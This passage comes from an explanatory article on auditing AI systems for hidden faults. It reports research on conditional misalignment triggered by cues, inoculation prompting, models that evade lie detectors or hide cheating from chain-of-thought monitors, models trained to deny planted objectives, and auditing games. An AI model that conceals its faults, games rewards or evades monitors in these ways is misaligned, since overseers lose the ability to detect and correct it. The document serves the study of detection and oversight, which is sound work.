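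In one mixture of recipes, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was normal. When GPT-4o was trained on a version with 20% fish recipes, two standard tests did not detect the problem. The model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions, one of which comes from a user who is bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

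A larger experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the form text takes inside code. With this prompt, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 at 20% insecure code, and to 25.0% and 43.3% at 90%. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed GPT-4o's rate when the prompt was present.

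A tester who thought to use the coding prompt would need about 12 samples to see a misaligned answer from the 20% version of GPT-4o. If the cue appeared in one in 1,000 test prompts and the model behaved well on the rest, the tester would need about 13,400 samples.

Training on benign data afterwards removed much more of the misalignment, but not all of it. After 10,000 benign examples, a GPT-4o that had first been fine-tuned on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. That was about ten times its rate without the prompt, and the original GPT-4o gave none. However, this amounts to only about ten of the 2,400 answers sampled, and most of them came from two of the eight questions. The result is good evidence that some misalignment survived, though only weak evidence that it poses a serious danger.

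### Unpredictable cues

In a test of inoculation prompting, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that described it as a maximally truth-seeking AI. Those prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. The inoculated model's highest rate of misaligned answers was 31%.

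In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1% of answers when they had no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The persona could also return when the prompt told the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters, or to be funny when roleplaying. The instruction to be funny produced the name in 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. Even a tester who knew exactly what went into training would have struggled to guess which prompts would bring the persona back.

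With a different inoculation prompt, though, the persona disappeared in every training run and came back only under prompts very close to the original.

Models also gave fewer misaligned answers when their training more closely resembled a developer's own. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When it learned from its own outputs, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training examples cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

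Anthropic has begun to use inoculation prompting when it trains Claude with reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons and then writes its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues cite work in this setting by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they do not establish how much conditional misalignment remains after reinforcement learning with inoculation prompting.

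### Did the repair hide anything?

*Conditional misalignment* includes an important caveat, which is that the remedies often lowered the rate of bad answers even when the cue was present. One way to picture this is to let $k(x)$ be 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it does not, and to write the rate of misaligned answers as

$$a + b\,k(x).$$

Here $a$ is the general tendency and $b$ is what the cue adds. Fine-tuning on bad data raises both. The remedies bring $a$ close to zero and usually reduce $b$ by less. The repaired model is safer in every situation, but the standard questions measure only $a$ and no longer give any sign of $b$. The Hitler persona is the exception, because with the cue, the name appeared more often after inoculation than without inoculation.

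The bad data may also do more than the repair to create the cue. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* trained three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on harmful examples that all contained a trigger, with no benign data. The models gave misaligned answers 0.0 to 1.0% of the time without the trigger and 12.2 to 22.8% of the time with it. Rephrasing the trigger made little difference. A consistent feature of the bad examples was therefore enough to confine the behaviour, without any good examples for contrast.

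In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) raise a related problem with how researchers measure success. Inoculation changes the prompt between training and testing, and this change can weaken a learned trait whatever the prompt says. They repeated seven published experiments on small models and added irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In most setups, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some of the traits the model was learning. Even swapping one neutral system prompt for another made emergent misalignment look weaker. But in the experiment that taught models to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread further.

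Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt reduced this dependence on exact text. It brought back traits the researchers wanted to keep, but in most setups also the unwanted ones. Riché and nielsrolf think part of the benefit measured in earlier work on inoculation may come from the mismatch between prompts, though they do not think those results are wrong. They ran each condition once, so they cannot say how large that part is.

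Their criticism implies that any test whose prompts look unlike the training data can underestimate a tendency, whether or not anyone tried to repair the model. It also suggests a partial solution, since a developer usually has the training data and can write test prompts in the same formats. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' work, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks with tools. Using the training formats would have helped here, because anyone who knew that the model had learned to cheat on such tasks could have thought to test it on them.

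### Hidden from one detector

Training against a detector hides outputs in a narrower sense, mainly from testers who use the same detector. In the worked example on reward penalties, a strong penalty ($\lambda/\beta = 6$) left 2.5% of outputs in the category, and the detector missed nearly all of them. Because it recognises only 0.05% of all outputs as belonging to the category, a tester using it would need about 5,500 samples to find one case, compared with about 120 for a tester with a perfect judge.

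The remaining faults are therefore hard to find only for testers who overlook the same things the developer does. The cheating experiments in *HACKTRACE* are consistent with this, because a second detector still caught nearly all the cheats that the first one missed.

A model can easily evade a lie detector through its choice of words. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes models trained with a lie detector in the loop. Some of them learned to give technically false answers that relied on vague language or partial truths, and these earned much lower lie scores than plain falsehoods. The same kind of training can also make a model more honest. The paper recommends an accurate detector and a strong pull towards an honest reference model, which means a large $\beta$ in the notation for penalties.

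A restriction that removes the evidence of a fault is worse than one that removes only the most recognisable examples of the fault. When OpenAI penalised a model for thoughts about cheating, the thoughts disappeared from its chain of thought but the model kept cheating. Penalising a model for admitting a fault could also hide the fault without correcting it.

### Denial when asked

Many models with planted faults admit them when asked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a simple question, such as whether the model has just lied, therefore looks like an excellent test, although a more capable model with a reason to lie would probably deny it. Researchers can train a model not to admit its fault, but they then have trouble confirming that the fault is still there.

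In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by planting faults that affect both what a model does and what it says about itself. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using either documents describing the behaviour or example conversations. They then trained each model not to confess by having it imitate evasive answers. A stronger version of this training also marked real confessions as bad examples. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

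The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained to imitate evasive answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Because the groups differ in both respects, the gap does not isolate the effect of suppressing confessions. In models that had learned from documents, the stronger training lowered the success rate of the investigator's best method only from 86.6% to 82.6%. In models that had learned from conversations, it removed most of that method's advantage over plain questioning.

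Sheshadri and colleagues did not run the investigator on models without any training against confessing, so the full effect of that training on detection is unknown. They report that the investigator often found concealed behaviours that showed in ordinary answers. One model withheld information from users who might harm animals, and the investigator identified this in 60 of 64 runs by chatting with different versions of the model, even though they rarely confessed. Denials seriously hinder detection mainly when the behaviour is also rare or conditional.

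### Trained and prompted concealment

An auditor who does not know what a model might be hiding cannot ask about it directly. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether concealment leaves traces in text on unrelated subjects. They made models feign ignorance of a harmless topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplied a password. Some models learned to do this through fine-tuning, and others followed an instruction in the prompt. All of them wrote short stories unrelated to the topic, and the researchers used a small classifier to try to tell these stories from those of honest models.

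The classifier was right 98% of the time about trained concealment but only 63% of the time about prompted concealment, where guessing would give 50%. The fine-tuned models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, which probably made their concealment easier to detect. Ten computer science students were right 70% of the time about trained concealment and 64% of the time about prompted concealment.

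Prompted concealment became harder to detect as models grew. The classifier did no better than chance on Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when it was trained on examples from the same model. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, it was less accurate on prompted concealment in the larger models but still detected trained concealment at every size.

Trained concealment is probably harder to detect in a commercial model than it was in these tests. The fine-tuning visibly damaged the models' writing, which a developer would try hard to avoid, and the researchers tested no fine-tuned model above 32 billion parameters. But "chance" here refers only to stories about other things. Someone who asked these models about a famous footballer would notice straight away that they avoided the subject.

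### Testing only the product

When a system prompt or filter hides a tendency, a developer can reveal it by removing the prompt or filter, but an outsider who uses the finished product cannot. Restricted outputs could appear at a rate of 0.005% because the model produces them 0.1% of the time and a filter catches 95% of them, or because the model produces them 5% of the time and a filter catches 99.9%. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases by testing the product alone. The difference matters whenever the filter is missing, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

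Developers can test a lower layer alone, which makes it easier to detect tendencies that upper layers hide. In the earlier example, they need 3,000 samples from the unfiltered model instead of 60,000 from the product. Outsiders can sometimes test a lower layer too, as LMArena's users did when they tried GPT-5.5 without the goblin instruction.

A restriction added by training is harder to switch off than a prompt or a filter, because training changes the model's weights. The closest substitute for switching it off is to test a copy of the model saved before that training, though the copy may lack abilities the test needs.

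The other reply is that filters produce logs. Suppose a model produces a restricted output in 0.1% of a million conversations. A filter that catches 95% of these outputs blocks 950 of the 1,000 and can record every one. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, the log contains about 500 false alarms, so roughly two thirds of its entries are real. This makes the tendency much easier for people inside the company to study, because without the filter the 1,000 outputs would be scattered among a million answers that nobody was reading.

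However, the filter's log contains only what the classifier recognises, and it is useful only if someone reads it. If the filter blocks a request before the model answers, the log contains the request but not the answer the model would have given. Outside auditors can use the log only if the developer gives them access.

How much the upper layers hide the lower ones therefore depends mostly on the observer's access. They hide little from a developer that examines its own layers, but may hide a great deal from a regulator, researcher or customer who can only use the product.

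### When the restricted output is evidence

Some restrictions cover statements that could help to reveal a problem, such as a model's reports about its own states. A developer may have good reasons to stop a chatbot from claiming to have feelings, but doing so might also make the model a worse source of information about itself.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) argues that restrictions do make hidden tendencies harder to detect. DeTure, an independent researcher who credits Claude as a co-author, analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model named a writing prompt it would enjoy, answered it, and then filled in a survey about what doing so had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experience in 18.0% of surveys. Some models' answers differed between the two stages. GPT-5.1, for example, denied preferences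 5% of the time and experience 85% of the time. Models that made denials still tended to choose themes close to consciousness, such as erasure and libraries of possible books.

DeTure concludes that a model trained to misrepresent its own states cannot be trusted to report accurately on anything else, but the study does not test this. It surveys released models without comparing them to versions that lack that training, and it does not measure whether models that deny experience are less honest about other things. It also cannot establish that the denials are false, since a model's interest in libraries is weak evidence of an inner life.

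*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) accepts a much smaller part of the argument, that a model's statement about its experience should not count as evidence if developers trained the model to make it. This applies equally to a model trained to claim feelings. Getting around the denials doesn't settle whether a model has experience either. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models which normally deny experience often describe one when a prompt directs them to attend to their own processing. But as *Who Put the I in AI?* points out, they may simply be drawing on the way people write about themselves.

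Experiments in which researchers control a model's internal states are more useful, because the right answer is known. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal states and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Google's Gemma3-27B answered yes in 10.8% of the trials with an injection and in none of those without. After the researchers removed the direction that controls refusal, the model detected 63.8% of injections and wrongly reported one in 7.3% of the trials without any. The researchers suspect refusal training had taught the model to deny having internal states.

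The original model's denials were weak evidence that a trial contained no injection. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" from the original model lowers the chance of one only from 50% to 47%. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, a "no" lowers it to 28%. A "yes" became slightly less reliable, since about one in ten "yes" answers is now a false alarm.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude. Some older versions tended to refuse such tests, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better on them.

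But the post-training that makes a model deny its states may also give it the ability to report them. Before any post-training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers were useless. In a series of saved copies of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared after preference training with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce it. A developer would therefore not get more reliable reports by going back to the model before post-training.

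Removing refusals can also make a model worse at reporting that its answer was tampered with. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured how well models recognise, after answering, that an attacker wrote the beginning of their answer. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma-3-27B reduced its recognition score to 2.4 percentage points, compared with 17.6 after removing random directions. In the smaller models, removing a random direction caused some of the same drop, so the role of refusal in those models is less clear.

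The two results probably differ because refusal has a different role in each task. A model that detects its own tendency to refuse a harmful answer has a good clue that it did not write the opening, and removing its refusals removes that clue. An injected thought about bread gives the model no reason to refuse, so in that task refusal training only interferes with an honest answer. A developer using self-reports in an audit would have to check, for each kind of report, whether the restriction blocks the answer or helps to produce it.

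### Several layers at once

Nobody seems to have measured how combining several layers of restriction changes an auditor's chance of finding a hidden tendency. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards, but they measured how many attacks got through. *AuditBench* comes closest, because it varied both how a model learned a behaviour and how strongly later training discouraged confessions. However, it did not add a filter, and its system prompt only gave the model a name.

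The 400-fold increase in the sampling example is therefore hypothetical. It assumes that the filter still catches 95% of restricted outputs after training. If training mainly removes the obvious cases, the filter will catch a smaller share of what remains, so the product would let through more restricted outputs than expected and its fault would be easier to find. If training instead leaves behaviour that appears only in response to an unusual cue, ordinary test prompts could miss it however many samples the tester takes.

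An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would plant a known fault in one model and add the training, the system prompt and the filter in every combination. Auditors with a fixed budget would look for the fault in each version. Some would have access only to the product, and others to the separate layers and the filter's log. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the difficulty comes from the restrictions and how much from the auditors' lack of access.

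## How to audit each layer

An *audit* of a layer is a test that could show the layer does not do what its owner claims, so the claim has to be specific enough to be proved false. An auditor with the data could test "our filter removes 95% of documents that explain how to grow dangerous viruses", but nobody can test "we remove harmful text from our training data".

An auditor's access determines which claims they can test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes several kinds of access. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights, architecture and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, logs, source code, custom fine-tuning and versions of the model not trained to refuse. Third parties often get only black-box access.

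### Training data

To find out what a data filter missed, an auditor has to read some of the documents it kept. Unwanted documents are rare, so a purely random sample wastes effort. The auditor can instead sort the kept documents into bands by classifier score and sample each band separately. If band $s$ contains $N_s$ documents, and the auditor reads $n_s$ of them and finds $m_s$ unwanted ones, the estimated number of misses is

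$$\hat M = \sum_s N_s\,\frac{m_s}{n_s}.$$

Suppose a filter removed 440,000 unwanted documents and kept 100 million documents, of which 1 million scored just below its threshold. The auditor reads 1,000 of these borderline documents and finds 40 unwanted ones, which suggests about 40,000 misses. The auditor then reads 1,000 of the other 99 million and finds none. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of them could still be unwanted, or almost 300,000 documents. The filter's recall could therefore be from about 57% to 92%. Most of the uncertainty comes from documents that the classifier confidently kept, so an auditor who reads only borderline cases learns little about how many of those are unwanted.

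An auditor can search the filtered training corpus for distinctive passages from papers known to be dangerous. One match proves that the filter missed something, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it worked, because the same facts may appear in translation or paraphrase. The auditor can also add a few hundred known unwanted documents to the raw text and count how many get through the filter. These documents have to look like real web pages, or the test will overestimate or underestimate how well the filter works. Both tests require access to the text, or at least permission to run queries on it.

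*Data attribution* works in the other direction, from a behaviour back to the examples that taught it. Let $R(D)$ be the rate of the behaviour in a model trained on dataset $D$. The contribution of a set of examples $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = R(D) - R(D \setminus S).$$

Computing this exactly requires a new training run for every set of examples, so researchers rank the examples with a score that takes less compute, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain once. They need to retrain because the ranking alone is only a guess about the cause.

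### Preferences and rewards

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies this method to the preference data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and copies of the model saved between training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied with them, but only when they included a formatting instruction. For example, it complied with a request for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. Without the word limit, the model refused both before and after DPO.

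The researchers collected 150 such requests that the earlier copy refused and the later copy answered. They fed both answers through the earlier copy and averaged its internal states over each answer. Write this average as $\bar h(x,y)$. The direction of the unwanted change is then

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_i \bigl[\bar h(x_i, y_i^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar h(x_i, y_i^{\text{SFT}})\bigr],$$

and each training pair $j$ gets the score

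$$s_j = \cos\bigl(v,\ \bar h(x_j, y_j^{+}) - \bar h(x_j, y_j^{-})\bigr).$$

A high score means preferring $y_j^+$ to $y_j^-$ pushes the model in the unwanted direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs, repeated the DPO stage, and tested each new model on 120 requests from real users.

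| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following and false refusals, while swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. Scoring the whole dataset cost about \$30 in computing, compared with \$320 for a method based on gradients and \$500 for a language-model judge. These prices exclude retraining. The other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

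Goodfire takes the success of swapping the labels as a sign that many pairs were mislabeled. Removing the pairs gives clearer evidence that they caused the fault, because swapping also adds 30,000 examples that train the model to refuse, which would probably reduce harmful answers even if the original labels had been defensible. Some of those labels were defensible. For example, one preferred answer was a poem mocking a public figure's looks, which many developers would allow.

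This method requires existing examples of the fault. The researchers also grouped the changes between the two copies without choosing a behaviour in advance. The groups showed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, but the researchers do not claim that this grouping would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

An auditor can test a reward model more directly with *matched pairs*, which are two versions of one answer that differ only in the restricted category. For each pair, the auditor computes

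$$\delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^{C}) - r(x_i, y_i^{0}),$$

where $y_i^C$ contains the category and $y_i^0$ does not. OpenAI's goblin audit compared separate outputs for the same task, so the outputs with goblins could have scored higher for being livelier in other ways too. A matched pair would keep the whole answer and change "a goblin in the code" to "a bug in the code". The auditor also needs control edits, such as swapping in some other unexpected noun, because almost any edit can make a sentence better or worse.

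Even a small average gap matters because, under ideal training, it multiplies the probability of the favoured version relative to the other by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.1 multiplies it by about 2.7. For a penalty, the auditor expects $\delta_i$ to be negative and should include reworded versions of the fault, since a penalty tends to miss them.

To audit preference training, the auditor can take all the stored pairs in which exactly one answer contains the category and count how often human raters preferred that answer. A share far from 50% may mean that the category influenced their choices, though differences in length or accuracy could also explain it.

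For these tests, an auditor needs the preference data, the reward model and the code that connects the reward model to training. That code may send the graders text they should not receive. The auditor can check for this by putting a harmless marker in the model's reasoning and searching the graders' input for it, which would expose accidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### System prompts

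A published system prompt is easy to inspect, but the product may not run the published text, so an auditor with access to the company's servers should compare it with the prompt in use. Comparing successive versions of the prompt shows which lines changed and when. To measure the effect of a change, the auditor runs the same test prompts with the old and new versions on the same model weights. If the company also updated the model that day, a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new prompt with the effect of the new model.

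To find out whether a particular line works, the auditor removes it and tests again. If $s$ is the full prompt and $s_{-j}$ is the prompt without line $j$, the line's effect is

$$E_j = R(s_{-j}) - R(s),$$

where $R$ is now the leak rate. If a line lowers leaks from 2% to 0.8%, the auditor needs about 1,500 answers with the line and 1,500 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing every line of a 50-line prompt this way takes 76,500 answers.

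Removing one line at a time can also mislead an auditor when two lines have the same effect. For example, OpenAI's instruction about goblins appeared twice in the Codex prompt. Deleting either copy alone might have changed nothing, and an auditor could have concluded that both were useless. Auditors should therefore also test removing all lines on the same subject together. The same tests can reveal a rule's side effects if they include some questions unrelated to it.

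### Filters

The basic test of a filter is to send it *seeded cases*, examples the auditor already knows to be restricted, and count how many it blocks. The auditor should send them straight to the filter if possible, because otherwise the model may refuse first and the auditor may count that refusal as a block. If a filter blocks all of 300 seeded cases, its true miss rate on cases of that kind could still be about 1%. The cases should include translations, disguised content and requests split into parts. Paid attackers, like those who tested Claude's filters, instead show how much work it takes a determined person to get through.

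Measuring false blocks requires experts to read a random sample of blocked requests and decide which ones belonged to the restricted category. If 60 of 400 did, the filter's precision is about 15%. Complaints are a poor substitute because they come mainly from persistent users. Because false blocks concentrate in certain fields, the auditor should also separately sample requests from groups such as chemists and security researchers.

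The log of blocked requests doesn't show what the filter missed. To find misses, the auditor has to read a sample of the traffic that the filter let through, with extra samples near the threshold, as with a data filter. This traffic is the hardest evidence for an outsider to obtain because it consists of users' private conversations.

### Switching the layers on in turn

A developer can measure what each layer adds to the others by running the same test prompts on the base model and then again after adding each layer. Separate audits do not measure this. Suppose the leak rate is 20% for the base model, 2% after training, 0.8% with the system prompt added and 0.04% with the filter as well. Training reduced leaks 10-fold, the prompt 2.5-fold and the filter 20-fold, for a combined reduction of $10 \times 2.5 \times 20 = 500$-fold.

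These factors depend on the order in which the layers are added. Suppose further tests give 16% with only the prompt, 0.4% with only the filter, 0.32% with the prompt and filter, and 0.1% with training and the filter. The developer can then calculate each layer's reduction for other orders.

| Order of switching on | Training | Prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, prompt, filter | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
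| Prompt, training, filter | 20 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Filter, training, prompt | 4 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Filter, prompt, training | 8 | 1.25 | 50 |

The factors in every row multiply to 500, but the apparent contribution of training ranges from 4-fold to 20-fold. In this example, the prompt has little effect on the base model because that model has not yet been trained to follow it. The filter catches 98% of the base model's blatant outputs but only 95% of the subtler ones that remain after training. Training appears to contribute least when it is added right after the filter, because the filter would have caught many of the outputs that training prevents.

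A team that wants its layer to look good can therefore choose the order that favors it. Averaging over all six orders is fairer and gives leak-rate reductions of about 9-fold for training, 1.8-fold for the prompt and 32-fold for the filter (using geometric means, which keep the product at 500). By the same figures, removing only the prompt from the full stack would raise the leak rate from 0.04% to 0.1%, removing only the training would raise it to 0.32%, and removing only the filter would raise it to 0.8%. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the prompt or the filter, at a leak rate of 2%.

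Lower rates take more answers to measure. Estimating a rate of 0.04% to within a fifth of its value takes about 240,000 answers, compared with about 12,000 for a rate of 0.8%. The developer should count false refusals in the same runs, because a layer that adds little safety may still block many harmless requests.

### The model beneath the prompt and the filter

With the system prompt and output filter off, an auditor can examine the trained model itself, for example by comparing it with a checkpoint from before a training stage, as the OLMo 2 researchers did. The comparison covers only the prompts the auditor tries. Plain harmful requests would not have revealed OLMo's fault, because both versions refused them.

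An auditor can also fine-tune the model briefly on the restricted behaviour and measure how fast it returns. This test needs a control model that never had the behaviour. Some auditors instead fine-tune a model to answer honestly and then ask it about hidden behaviours. The extra training may erase a hidden behaviour while teaching the model to report things it does not do, so the auditor has to check that the model still has the behaviour when it reports it.

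The third way is to read the model's activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this helps detect lies. They trained small classifiers on replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, some of which the researchers had instructed to lie. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, where guessing gives 0.5. With 3,000 conversations but no access to internal layers, the classifiers scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing.

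The same classifiers did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for two models it fell to about chance on one kind of lie. More training data often made this worse. The classifiers seem to have partly learned to detect that a model was told to lie, so a high score on familiar lies is weak evidence that they would catch a model that deceives for some other reason.

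### Finding a planted objective

In an *auditing game*, researchers hide a fault in a model and challenge others to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic, published in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and to conceal this. Three of four teams worked out the objective, but the fourth, which could use the model only through a public-style interface, did not.

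This is encouraging evidence that access helps, but only one team lacked it. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the reward models' supposed errors. They could therefore find the secret written down, whereas training data would seldom describe an ordinary fault in a commercial model.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), later published on Anthropic's blog, describes an open version of the model built from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained it on documents describing 52 such errors, used DPO to favour answers that exploited them, then used DPO again to make it resist questioning. The model also exploited five errors that the researchers had left out of the DPO stage, so it had learned something more general than a fixed set of exploits.

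Before the last stage, an automated questioner could get the model to confess. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the secret. Two techniques that had revealed relevant information in the original game also failed on the new model. Asking the model to write the user's next message had worked in 1.2% of the original samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant behaving strangely had worked in 11.4%.

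The researchers found one remaining internal signal with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical text. The signal was a feature that was active exactly where the model exploited an error, and it also responded to the documents that had taught the objective. But the same feature responds to chemistry and technology in the original Llama. The researchers also knew the objective before they looked, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

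### Traces of fine-tuning

Planted faults can be far easier to read from a model's activations than from its answers. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other researchers and they themselves had fine-tuned on narrow subjects, including false facts about baking and risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens:

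$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\bigr].$$

The researchers then translated this difference into words and also added it to the model's states while it wrote. For a model trained on baking documents, the words were mostly about cooking. When they strengthened the difference, a harmless request could produce text close to the training data.

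An AI investigator with these results and five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, and with 50 questions, it did so for 39%. With the results, it got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

The likely cause is that every document in such a dataset is about the same subject, so the model can predict them all a little better by keeping that subject slightly active, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed the difference from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace, sometimes with only one unrelated document for every ten on the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

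### The Model Organism Lottery

If the traces come from narrow training, tools that look excellent on planted faults may do badly on natural ones. In July 2026, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 models of about a billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

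The researchers planted the quirks by seven methods. Six trained a finished model further, using example chats, documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk to the model's original preference data and repeated that whole stage of training, which is closer to how a developer might create a fault by accident. For nearly all the models, the researchers adjusted the training until those with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so differences in detection could not come simply from some quirks being more visible in the answers.

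Detection still varied widely. One of the four tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. With this tool and with steering, detection was usually lowest or second lowest for the models with the quirk in their original preference data. The ranking of the other methods changed from quirk to quirk. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made no difference in four, so the remedy that worked for Minder and colleagues was unreliable here.

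The researchers also had some of these models teach their quirks to a different base model through ordinary conversations. The oracle identified the quirk in these students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models of the same architecture. When the teacher had been trained with DPO, the oracle identified the student's quirk 5.6% of the time. A student learns from its teacher's normal writing, so it may not pick up the odd style of a purpose-built dataset.

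More realistic training therefore often, but not always, left weaker traces. The *logit lens*, which reads a model's internal states as if they were about to become its next word, did comparatively well on the realistic version of the Italian food quirk. All the models were small and all the quirks were harmless. The best results also came from comparing a model with its original, and a frontier model may have no clean original.

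"Realistic" can also mean that a model still works properly after someone has planted the fault. The pattern can reverse under that definition. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retested 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.76.

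They then planted medical biases in 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. A related tool found more evidence of this dosing bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less evidence of a bias about women's diagnoses in models that conversed better. These correlations point in opposite directions, so damage to the model cannot be the only thing that determines how easily a tool can detect a fault.

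### How far to trust the tools

When a tool reports a fault, the auditor can often confirm it with further prompts. A clean result is harder to use because its value depends on how often the tool catches real faults. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden fault, and the tool raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. If the tool catches 91% of faults, as Minder and colleagues' investigator did, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 9%. If it catches 10.8%, the oracle's average for the Lottery's realistic models, a clean result lowers the chance only to 48%. Nobody knows the catch rate for natural faults in frontier models.

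In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues also compared 13 sets of tools for their AI investigator. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to activations. It had a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, the advantage disappeared, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

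Tools that read or changed the activations helped with some models. The investigator identified one model's hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. On the hardest models to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator pursued these false leads.

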